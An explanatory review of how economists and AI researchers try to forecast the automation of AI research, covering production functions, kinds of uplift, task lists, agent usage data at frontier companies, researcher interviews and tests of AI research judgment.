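# Using AI researchers' judgments to forecast the automation of AI research

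## What is being forecast, and what researchers and economists each know

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do work that AI researchers and engineers would otherwise do, in part or in full. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the companies building frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, already use their best models to help build the next ones, often before the public has access to them. There is wide disagreement about how much this speeds up AI progress now and how much it will in the future. Answering that question takes both economists' models of how labour and equipment turn into new technology and AI researchers' knowledge of what fills their days and what holds them up.

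### How companies improve a frontier model

A company can get a better model by using more computing power to train it, or by doing research to find ways to get more out of the same computing power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this research into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results.

Suppose a researcher suspects that near-identical web pages in the training data waste training time. She writes code to filter them out, then trains two small models, one on the filtered data and one on the original. While they train, someone has to watch for crashes and faulty chips. If the filtered data gives a better model, she repeats the comparison with larger models, because a gain in a small model may disappear in a large one. If the gain holds up, the filter becomes part of the next large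 training run, along with many other changes that passed similar tests.

Experimental compute is the computing power used for such trial runs. Choosing which ideas to use it on takes research judgment, which people in the field often call research taste.

The usual measure of the result is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the old level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, a single figure for how much a company has put into a model.

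### The feedback loop

AI systems can now do part of this work, including writing and debugging the code, producing training data and grading the outputs of other models. One employee of a frontier company told the Georgetown workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. As AI improves, it does more of the research that produces better AI.

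The idea of automating AI research predates the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

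The word "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost every technology contributes to its own improvement to some degree, but most never improve explosively. New ideas can become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, or a shortage of something like computing power can limit progress.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI is "accelerating AI research" may mean any of these:

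1. AI does many research tasks.
2. Each researcher produces more.
3. AI progress as a whole speeds up.
4. The speedup sustains itself.

A bakery shows how each claim can be true while the next is false. Suppose it buys a machine that weighs, kneads and shapes dough. The machine does three of the baker's jobs, but if the baker spends the saved hours clearing jams and throwing out misshapen loaves, the bakery has no more dough ready by morning than before. Suppose instead that the machine works well and each baker prepares twice as much dough. If the bakery's only oven was already full every night, it still sells the same number of loaves. Now suppose the oven had room to spare, so sales rise, and the owner spends the extra income on improving the machine. The first improvement raises output by 30%, the next by 10%, and the one after that by 3%. The bakery now produces bread faster, and each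 gain has paid for the next, but its growth is slowing toward zero.

The same gaps appear in AI research. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), seven technical staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finished the tasks they gave to an AI coding agent roughly 1.5 to 13 times faster than they would have without it. The paper estimates that their true productivity gain was substantially lower, because they chose which tasks to hand over. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, if AI did 80% of a project instantly, the project could finish at most five times faster, because the remaining 20% would still take as long as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that human review became the new bottleneck at the company as its AI model Claude wrote more of the code.

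Faster researchers do not guarantee faster progress. Experiments need chips, and a researcher who can write ten experiments a day gains little if the cluster can run only one. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), an early interview study with AI researchers, left open how automating tasks would translate into progress on whole projects.

Forecasts diverge most on the last step, from a speedup to one that sustains itself. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. Steady growth does not count, however fast. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants had quite different pictures of what comes next. In one, AI first adds perhaps 20% to research productivity, then multiplies it by ten, then by a hundred, overcoming each bottleneck as it arises. In another, research becomes just as automated,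 but each round of improvement brings smaller gains than the one before, and capabilities level off. In a third, progress is rapid but keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. All three begin with AI doing more and more research tasks, so forecasters cannot use a rising share of automated tasks to tell them apart.

### Kinds of uplift

"Uplift" is the common word for what AI adds to a person's work, and it covers several quantities. METR (2026) distinguishes them using the example of a software engineer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests (packages of code changes for colleagues to approve). Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each a day. AI then halves the time a pull request takes, while documents take as long as before. If the engineer still splits the day evenly, they now produce four documents and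 eight pull requests.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | Code per hour of coding, with and without AI | 2.00 |
| Speed uplift, old tasks | Time for 4 documents and 4 pull requests: 8 hours against 6 | 1.33 |
| Speed uplift, new tasks | Time for 4 documents and 8 pull requests: 12 hours against 8 | 1.50 |
| Value uplift | Worth of the whole day's work, with and without AI | 1.41 |

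The value figure depends on an assumption about what the work is worth. METR multiplies the number of documents by the number of pull requests and takes the square root, so having many of one is worth little without the other. The day's value then rises from 4 to about 5.66. Under METR's simplifying assumptions, value uplift always lies between the two speed figures. Someone who can rearrange the day gains more than the time saved on the old tasks. But counting the time the new tasks would have taken without AI exaggerates the gain, because nobody would have done so many of them.

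The spread between these measures widens as AI improves. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, speed uplift is 1.67 on the old tasks and 3 on the new ones, while value uplift is 2.24. METR calls work that people take on only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". An interactive dashboard for a researcher's data, an example from METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, can easily be one, and the hours it would have taken without AI are a poor guide to its value. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, likewise treats its estimates of the time saved by 41 engineers working on OpenAI's Codex software as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

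Two broader measures matter more for forecasting. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output, with computing power held fixed. Overall research speedup is the factor by which AI raises the pace of AI progress, after accounting for limits such as computing power. None of the numbers in the table measures either one, though public discussion often treats them as if they did.

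### The economist's tools

Estimating the pace of the whole field from one researcher's output requires a production function, which gives the output for every combination of inputs. METR's square root is a simple example. In models of AI research, the inputs are usually experimental compute and labour, including AI systems doing researchers' work.

An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. If 1% more researchers using the same number of chips produce 0.5% more research, the elasticity of research with respect to labour is 0.5.

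The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists call inputs complements when it is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When it is near zero, each input is almost useless without the other. Economists infer the elasticity from how firms respond to prices. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, from a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval. This means that when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, manufacturers use about 0.7% more capital per worker.

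Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, set out the two standard forms of the production function for AI research. Write K for experimental compute, L for labour, and γ for a weight between 0 and 1. The Cobb-Douglas form is

F = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

Here the exponents are the elasticities, and the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. The more general form, CES (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), lets that number, σ, take other values:

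F = [γ × K^r + (1−γ) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ−1)/σ

As σ approaches 1, CES turns into Cobb-Douglas. To see what σ does, give both inputs equal weight (γ = ½), start with one unit of each, and add labour while compute stays where it is. Research output then grows by these factors:

| σ | 2× labour | 10× labour | 100× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.41 | 3.72 | 5.04 |
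| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30.25 | none |

The four rows barely differ with twice the labour, so a company whose researchers had become twice as productive could hardly tell from its own results which row applied to it. With a hundred times the labour the rows differ greatly, and below 1 there is a limit that no amount of extra labour can exceed.

### What each side is missing

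Economists have the equations but lack the numbers to put in them. Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on a product of elasticities. One of these is the response of research effort to more capable AI, for which Cunningham and colleagues report "almost no evidence". They also found no data on how much AI companies spend running AI systems for their own research. To estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of their model to records from four companies. Compute and labour were substitutes in one version and complements in the other.

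The usual economic growth model may not hold for AI research. As Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, economists designed it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Forecasters now apply it to a research workforce that could grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. That workforce is also hard to measure. Earlier studies, for example, counted published papers on language models and so missed what the field borrowed from computer vision.

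Economists learn what researchers know mostly through trials and self-reports. In a randomised trial, AI is assigned to people or tasks at random, so people's choices about when to use it cannot explain the result. Such trials are becoming harder to run because more developers are unwilling to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour (METR, 2026). Self-reports, which are people's own estimates of how much they gain from AI, are cheap to collect and can reach insiders, the people working at companies that build frontier models. But they require people to imagine working without AI, and developers' estimates of their own speed have not always matched measured times. For predictions, some studies also recruit superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments but usually no special knowledge of AI.

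Insiders have "front-row seats", as Toner and colleagues put it, but each of them sees only part of the research process. An engineer may know that debugging takes up most of the week but not whether the next model would arrive sooner if debugging took no time. That depends on how many other teams are waiting for the same chips and whether the extra experiments would find anything.

As an easy way to combine the two kinds of knowledge, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with twice both. If a manager answers "a fifth more" to the question about researchers, an economist can infer an elasticity of about 0.26.

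## Dividing AI research into tasks and hours

Forecasters can divide research into tasks, find out which of them AI can do, and add up the hours those tasks take, instead of asking a manager for one overall figure. This requires a list of tasks, a measure of how much of each task AI does, and a record of how researchers spend their time. Epoch AI has drawn up a rough list, and OpenAI has used it to sort its own data, but there are still no good records of researchers' hours.

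### What eight researchers said in 2024

Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each. Four had helped develop large language models at frontier companies or on leading open-source projects. The others worked on subjects such as new model designs and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Owen asked them to walk through a typical day and to predict which of their tasks AI might take over in the next five years. From their answers he drew up this breakdown:

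| Task | Example | Prospects for automation, as seen in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Choosing a research direction | Harder |
| Detailed planning | Deciding which experiments to run first | Unclear |
| Prototype engineering | Writing a first working version of an idea | Easier |
| Performance engineering | Making existing code use less memory | Unclear |
| Debugging | Reproducing an error and finding its cause | Easier |
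| Organising large training jobs | Sharing out chips among experiments | Unclear |
| Monitoring training runs | Checking logs for signs of failure | Easier |
| Analysing results | Working out why a model behaves as it does | Harder |

Most participants also spent time talking to colleagues and reading other people's work. Researchers move back and forth between tasks. When a researcher testing an idea runs into a bug or an odd result, they guess at the cause and design a smaller experiment to check the guess. One participant expected to need about five rounds of debugging to get a fairly complex training method working.

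Six of the eight researchers stressed the importance of planning. One pointed out that if the topic is uninteresting or unimportant, the rest of the project will be too. Their descriptions suggested that planning takes little separate time, but Owen could not estimate the hours because people also plan while reading papers and designing experiments. All eight described coding and debugging as important and time-consuming. Senior people did less of this work themselves but spent much of their time managing the people who did it.

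All eight researchers expected engineering tasks such as coding and debugging to drive automation over the next five years, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two expected agents that could write code and run experiments from a plain-language description, which might automate half or more of their current work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected only a modest effect on research, and one called a 20 to 50% improvement from working alongside an AI assistant "pretty optimistic".

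Some of this disagreement was about the work rather than AI. Owen asked participants to imagine an agent that could carry out well-defined experiments, such as changing how a language model relates the words in a text to one another, then retraining and testing it. One participant, who had spent at least a month on experiments of this kind, said "60% of my time would be automated". Another thought the same agent would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Eight interviews are too few to show which answer is more typical, and a later round in 2025 covered only 25 people.

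### A task list for AI research

Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 occupations and the tasks and skills each involves. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 major studies of AI's effect on work and found that most existing research relies heavily on O\*NET.

O\*NET is too coarse for tracking AI research. As Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out, the closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first of its 15 tasks is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Almost everything an AI engineer does fits that description. A forecaster could not use that task to distinguish a company where AI only restarts crashed training runs from one where AI also chooses the experiments.

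Epoch AI therefore wrote a list for frontier AI companies alone, drawing on earlier studies and brainstorming. It contains more than sixty tasks in six categories:

- **Decide:** which projects to start or continue, and how to divide resources among them
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering plans
- **Build:** code and datasets
- **Run:** training runs, tests, computer hardware, and the service that delivers models to users
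- **Analyse:** the results of experiments, the behaviour of models, and work done elsewhere
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback, progress and decisions

Each category has subcategories. "Run", for example, covers watching training runs in progress, keeping the chips working, and keeping the public service reliable. The authors split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. They tried to be especially detailed about tasks that need research judgment, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

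They then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The right-hand column below, which is not Epoch's, illustrates the scale using the earlier example of a researcher who writes a filter to remove near-identical web pages from training data.

| Rating | What AI contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | She writes the filter alone |
| 1 | Occasional help that does not change how she works | She asks a chatbot how to measure the similarity of two pages |
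| 2 | Faster or better work on parts of the task | AI completes pieces of code that she has started, and she checks each one |
| 3 | Large parts of the task, under close direction | AI writes most of the filter, while she decides how similar is too similar and fits the pieces together |
| 4 | Most of the task, from a general request | She asks for a filter, corrects one wrong turn and approves the result |
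| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | AI writes, tests and installs the filter without her help |

The main weakness is that the authors did the rating themselves. They call it "quite subjective" and invite AI researchers to correct it. Outsiders also cannot try the models that companies use internally before release, so their ratings may lag behind what happens inside the companies.

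Turning the ratings into a single score would create further problems. An average of 3 could mean that AI does a large part of every task, or that it does half of the tasks alone (5) and barely helps with the rest (1). The ratings also don't include how long each task takes, so a ten-minute task would count as much as one that takes a month.

The list of tasks may also stop being relevant. Epoch AI notes that AI systems may not need to write summary memos if they can communicate with one another in other ways. People might keep writing memos for years, which would keep the score down without slowing research. Future systems might even make progress in ways that do not resemble human research.

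### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

Epoch suggested using the list to classify companies' internal records of AI use, and OpenAI did so within three months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the coding agents in the company's research organisation into Epoch's categories. It measures output in tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read and write.

In January 2026 the main use was writing code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the total.

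The growth in technical help has visible effects inside OpenAI. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. OpenAI reports that attendance fell during 2026 and that one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI does not know of another human-run channel that has received those requests instead.

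The small share for planning is limited evidence that agents do little of it. Planning took up little of researchers' time in 2024, so it might produce few tokens even if agents did all of it. A decision to drop a project fits into one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. Better evidence comes from OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

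By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than the total time people worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's prices for outside developers.

The figure measures how long agents run, often several at a time, and not how much they achieve, so it does not mean that OpenAI has the equivalent of three extra researchers for each one it employs. An agent might write in ten minutes what would take a person a day, or spend eight hours on an approach that fails. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

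OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Tasks that needed intervention would rate a 3 or a 4 on Epoch's scale, not a 5. The figure does not measure how much human time these tasks still take, because a quick correction and an hour of rework both count as an intervention.

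These data suggest that the researchers Owen interviewed were right about where automation would begin. Agents at OpenAI mostly wrote code at first, then took on more troubleshooting and monitoring, two kinds of work that Owen had listed as easier to automate. The two most optimistic participants also seem to have been closest on timing. They expected agents to carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years. Two years later, OpenAI reports having a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It says this meets a target it had set for September 2026.

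The pessimists could still be right to doubt that automating routine engineering would speed up research much, since usage logs are not enough to determine whether it does. The evidence also comes from one company, which sells the agents it describes.

### From hours to speed

A simple formula connects the share of work that AI speeds up to the speed of the whole. Suppose a researcher spends a share *s* of her hours on tasks that AI makes *g* times faster, and goes on doing the same tasks in the same proportions. Work that used to take one hour now takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*g* hours. Her total speed therefore rises by a factor of

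1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*g*)

By Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster a researcher can work overall. If AI makes half of her work eight times faster, an hour's work takes 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625 hours, so she works 1.78 times as fast overall. However fast AI becomes at that half, she can't work more than twice as fast overall.

| Share of hours affected | AI is 2× faster | AI is 8× faster | AI is instant |
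|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.11 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 4.71 | 10.00 |

Two of these rows roughly match answers that Owen received about an agent that can carry out well-defined experiments. One participant would hand over tasks that take up 60% of their time, so the agent could multiply their speed by at most 2.5. Another would save "hours or days" in a project of several months, which might be three days out of sixty, or 5%, for a limit of 1.05.

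The formula also works in reverse. The participant who thought a 20 to 50% improvement was optimistic in effect predicted that AI would save between a sixth and a third of the time the work now takes.

### The missing record of researchers' time

To apply the formula to a whole company, a forecaster needs to know how its researchers divide their hours. Owen recommended measuring this with screen recordings or similar methods, but no such study of professional machine-learning researchers appears to be public, nor does any diary study. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed software that would use AI to sort the activity on a researcher's screen into categories such as debugging, meetings and reviewing AI output. They noted that someone still had to build it and address employees' privacy concerns.

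Existing studies cover other kinds of work, often software development. *Time Warp* (2025), which compares developers' actual and ideal working weeks, cites earlier research based on surveys, interviews, observation and computer tracking. METR's trial of AI coding tools, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), studied developers who were maintaining open-source software rather than training models. Researchers labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks and found that developers with access to AI spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching for information, and a larger share prompting, reviewing and waiting.

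Machine-learning work is much less well documented. *Data Makes Better Data Scientists* (2024) logged every piece of code that 25 undergraduates ran during a standard machine-learning exercise. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) gives an approximate breakdown of one 80-hour project in which AI agents generated multiple-choice questions. The researcher spent 10% of the time defining the problem and 52.5% building and running the software pipeline, even though agents wrote all the questions. This fits Owen's picture of quick planning and slow engineering, but it is a single small project.

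### Why the mix of tasks shifts

Even a good time study would soon be out of date, because people divide their time differently once AI speeds up some of their tasks. If a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on coding and AI makes coding eight times faster, the coding takes 2.5 hours and the same week's work takes 22.5. Coding's share of the researcher's time falls from 50% to 11%.

Further progress in coding would now help her very little. Doubling AI's coding speed again, from eight to sixteen times, would raise her total speed only from 1.78 to 1.88 times its original level. Doubling the speed of the rest of her work instead would raise it to 3.2 times. OpenAI similarly expects the least automatable tasks in its own work to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

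In practice, she will keep working after 22.5 hours. She may spend the extra time on planning and meetings, or do more of the work that AI has sped up. METR (2026) gives an example of the latter. One staff member reviewed eight of their own pull requests and judged that about three and a half were work they would not have done without AI. By hand, that work would have taken about 47% of the total time for all eight. Some productivity estimates therefore account for researchers reallocating their time, which the fixed formula does not.

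The shift also makes it easy to put the wrong share into the formula, which should use the division of hours before AI. METR describes a researcher who spends four hours a day in meetings and four hours coding with AI, which makes coding four times faster. Without AI, the same work would have taken 20 hours, 16 of them coding, so METR puts the total gain at 2.5. Someone who set *s* to 0.5 because coding took up half of the day with AI would get only 1.6.

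If the researcher also spent half of each day coding before AI, then 1.6 is the speed uplift on the old tasks and 2.5 is the uplift on the new ones. A time study done today would record only how the researcher divides their hours now. To work out how they divided them before AI, a forecaster would also need to know how much faster AI has made each task.

### Why hours are a poor guide to importance

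The fixed formula gives every hour equal value. Suppose a researcher spends two hours of a 40-hour week choosing which ideas to test. If AI halves that time, the week's work takes 39 hours and she gains less than 3%. If AI instead helps her choose ideas that succeed twice as often, she gets twice as many improvements from the same week, but the formula would show no gain because she hasn't saved any time.

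This matters for interpreting the evidence from OpenAI. Agents could take over most of the hours in AI research while people still make the few decisions that determine whether those hours are well spent. A modest improvement in AI's research judgment could also matter more than a large increase in how much code it writes.

Hours can also be a misleading measure of research work. Chan and colleagues point out that reviewing AI output may take less time than doing the work by hand but demand more mental effort, and that screen recordings can't capture the thinking people do away from their desks. Working hours also leave out much of the time that projects spend waiting, because a person can do something else while a model trains. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that do research, waiting for training and getting the results graded took up 35 to 95% of the elapsed time in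 the runs with a time breakdown.

One of the pessimists Owen interviewed argued that when researchers do something new, writing the code helps them understand the problem. They see each decision that goes into the code and can revisit those decisions when something breaks. If an agent writes the code, the researcher saves time but may find it harder to interpret the results and choose the next experiment.

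## What researchers say in interviews about the obstacles to automation

Usage data can show which tasks AI has taken over, but not what keeps it from doing the rest. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, about three times as many as Epoch AI interviewed for its 2024 study. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and covered how AI might automate AI research, what could get in the way, and what the risks would be.

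### Who took part and who counted the answers

The interviewers invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. Seven came from a literature search for terms such as "intelligence explosion", and eight from workshops at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. The interviewers found the other ten through professional contacts and by asking participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, and four used to. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

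Most of the interviewees already thought the subject was worth an hour-long conversation. People who consider self-improving AI a fantasy are less likely to have written about it or to accept an invitation to discuss it.

Counting opinions in interviews requires coding, which means deciding which passages in a transcript express which view. Field drew up the themes and coded them alone. For the charts comparing groups of participants, Anthropic's model Claude read the anonymised transcripts one at a time and classified each person's position. The paper reports no check by a second coder, so it's unclear how often two readers would have agreed. They might not always have, since the paper reports in one place that all but one participant accept that AI might come to improve itself autonomously, and in another that two participants clearly dismiss the idea.

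### The obstacles they named

Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews. Some participants saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Data came up in five interviews. One company researcher saw no limit "other than maybe data" and thought data would determine how far self-improvement could go.

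A larger group, 15 of the 25, distinguished between having or judging research ideas and carrying them out. This group included both optimists and sceptics, who often expected the ideas to be harder to automate than the execution. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. Experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which, and a model trained on existing research tends to learn what is typical rather than what is exceptional.

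These counts show how many people raised each obstacle, not how many would have agreed that it was one if asked. They also don't measure how much each obstacle matters, so computing power isn't necessarily twice as important as data just because eleven people mentioned it and five mentioned data.

### When checking ideas is the hard part

Many of the 15 participants described the missing ability as creativity. Two disagreed because they thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas and the difficulty was "validation", or telling the good ones from the bad.

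Whether AI supplies more ideas or screens out bad ones matters for forecasts. Suppose a team has enough chips to test 100 ideas a month and one idea in fifty works, so it finds two improvements a month. An AI system that supplies ten times as many ideas of the same quality doesn't raise that number, because the team can still test only 100. If the system can instead recognise half of the bad ideas before anyone tests them, the team finds nearly four improvements a month with the same chips. A forecaster who treats AI only as extra labour could miss this difference.

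A company researcher suggested that self-improvement has a threshold, which depends partly on whether a model can evaluate and rank its own answers. Until recently, models couldn't do this. The researcher argued that once they can, human time will no longer be one of the main constraints on progress.

### The divide between companies and universities

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements to current methods. Academics were more divided, and several thought automation would take conceptual breakthroughs. There were exceptions, such as a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work and described that work as largely a search through the many choices that go into building a model.

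The two groups also differed in how much they talked about the subject. Every participant at a frontier company reported regular discussions of it at work, and one was impressed by how openly the company's leaders raised their worries. Academics had often given it little thought, and one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all.

Company researchers thought academics were wrong because they were too far from the work. One said that people inside the companies had watched several years of progress and seen the objections to it turn out to be false. Another found it ironic that academics seemed less aware of what was happening than politicians. Some academics agreed that their culture played a part, since universities reward criticism and academics remember decades of broken promises about AI. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion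 risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Sceptics replied that the companies depend on investors and so have reason to exaggerate. Participants at the companies offered another explanation for the divide, that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to leave academia and join them. If so, some of the divide existed before anyone saw a company's internal results, and company researchers' confidence is weaker evidence than it appears. Measuring how far incentives distort forecasts requires comparing past forecasts with what happened.

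The interviewers' use of Claude may also have exaggerated the divide. The only prompt printed in the paper was for a different question, and it included the kind of organisation the participant worked for. If the prompt about obstacles did too, Claude could have read an ambiguous remark as confident when it came from a company researcher and as doubtful when it came from a professor. The quotations make it hard to believe that the divide is only an artefact, but its size is very uncertain because the comparison is between just seven company researchers and nine academics.

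### Agents left alone with a research question

By mid-2026, AI agents were capable enough for researchers to test whether judgment is harder to automate than execution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers, and who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

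One question was whether changing a language model's weights could control its personality traits. The other was how to detect that a change in incoming data has made a model that predicts from tables less accurate. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and a separate budget for experiments.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the authors gave the finished papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five ways in which the agents failed:

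1. They misjudged what a publishable result requires, and drew conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.
2. When an experiment turned out to be badly designed, they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of finding a better design.
3. They didn't abandon failing projects and start again. One agent rejected six approaches to the detection problem within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.
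4. They managed their resources poorly, leaving more than half of their AI budget unspent.
5. They lost track of instructions, including page limits and rules about how long to explore before writing.

Poor budgeting and forgotten instructions have little to do with research judgment, so judgment was not the only thing holding the agents back.

The results also complicate the view that checking is the hard part. Each agent could send its draft to another AI reviewer that saw only the paper, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same problems as the human authors. The verdict was right, but the agents didn't rethink their projects, partly because they gave similar weight to the serious criticisms and the many minor ones mixed in with them. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well, and the study can't show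 whether this one could recognise good work.

The study covered only two projects, and the authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. No human researcher tried to answer the same questions in six days for comparison. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team repeated the detection project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check that the failures weren't specific to one model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, except that it used up its whole AI budget in just over two days.

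The study is good evidence that agents available in mid-2026 could do the engineering for these projects but not direct them. It doesn't measure how much the same agents would help a researcher who checked on them every few hours, which is closer to how companies use them.

### Choosing a better next step

A comparison by Anthropic seems to suggest the opposite. Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

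The judge preferred the proposal from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

Anthropic chose moments when the human had gone wrong, and says the comparison is not like for like, so the result doesn't mean that Claude makes better research decisions than Anthropic's staff. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments in which the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

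A rough calculation shows how much the selection matters. If one research decision in ten is a detour, and the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview, the judge would prefer the model's proposal in about 24% of all decisions. For that share to exceed half, more than two-thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be detours.

Nobody carried out the models' proposals, so the judge knew where the human's choice had led but had to guess where the model's would have led. A Claude judge may also favour suggestions from other Claude models. The test is better suited to comparing models, since they all faced the same situations. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that Claude was getting better at spotting poor decisions, but it doesn't show that Claude could choose which project to pursue.

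The two studies are therefore compatible. The agents in the shadow evaluation could also make local corrections, by rerunning experiments and adding checks, but they failed when they needed to reconsider the whole project. Anthropic itself reports large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals, and it later assessed Claude Fable 5.1 as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

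### Later tests of research judgment

AI has since improved fastest at designing experiments for problems that someone else has chosen. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill separately from coding by having each model propose experiments for another AI agent to run. They compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight problems, allowing 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip per attempt.

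The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental compute about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A score that took the model 10 hours of computing would have taken the human about 23. The best models' efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of compute used, had doubled only about every 15 months.

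This seriously challenges the claim that judgment will be automated last, but only for judgment on problems with a fast and reliable score, which all of these had. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few problems, a drop that size could be chance. They also found that no model's submission introduced a wholly new component. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so this is weaker evidence about AI's limits than it might seem.

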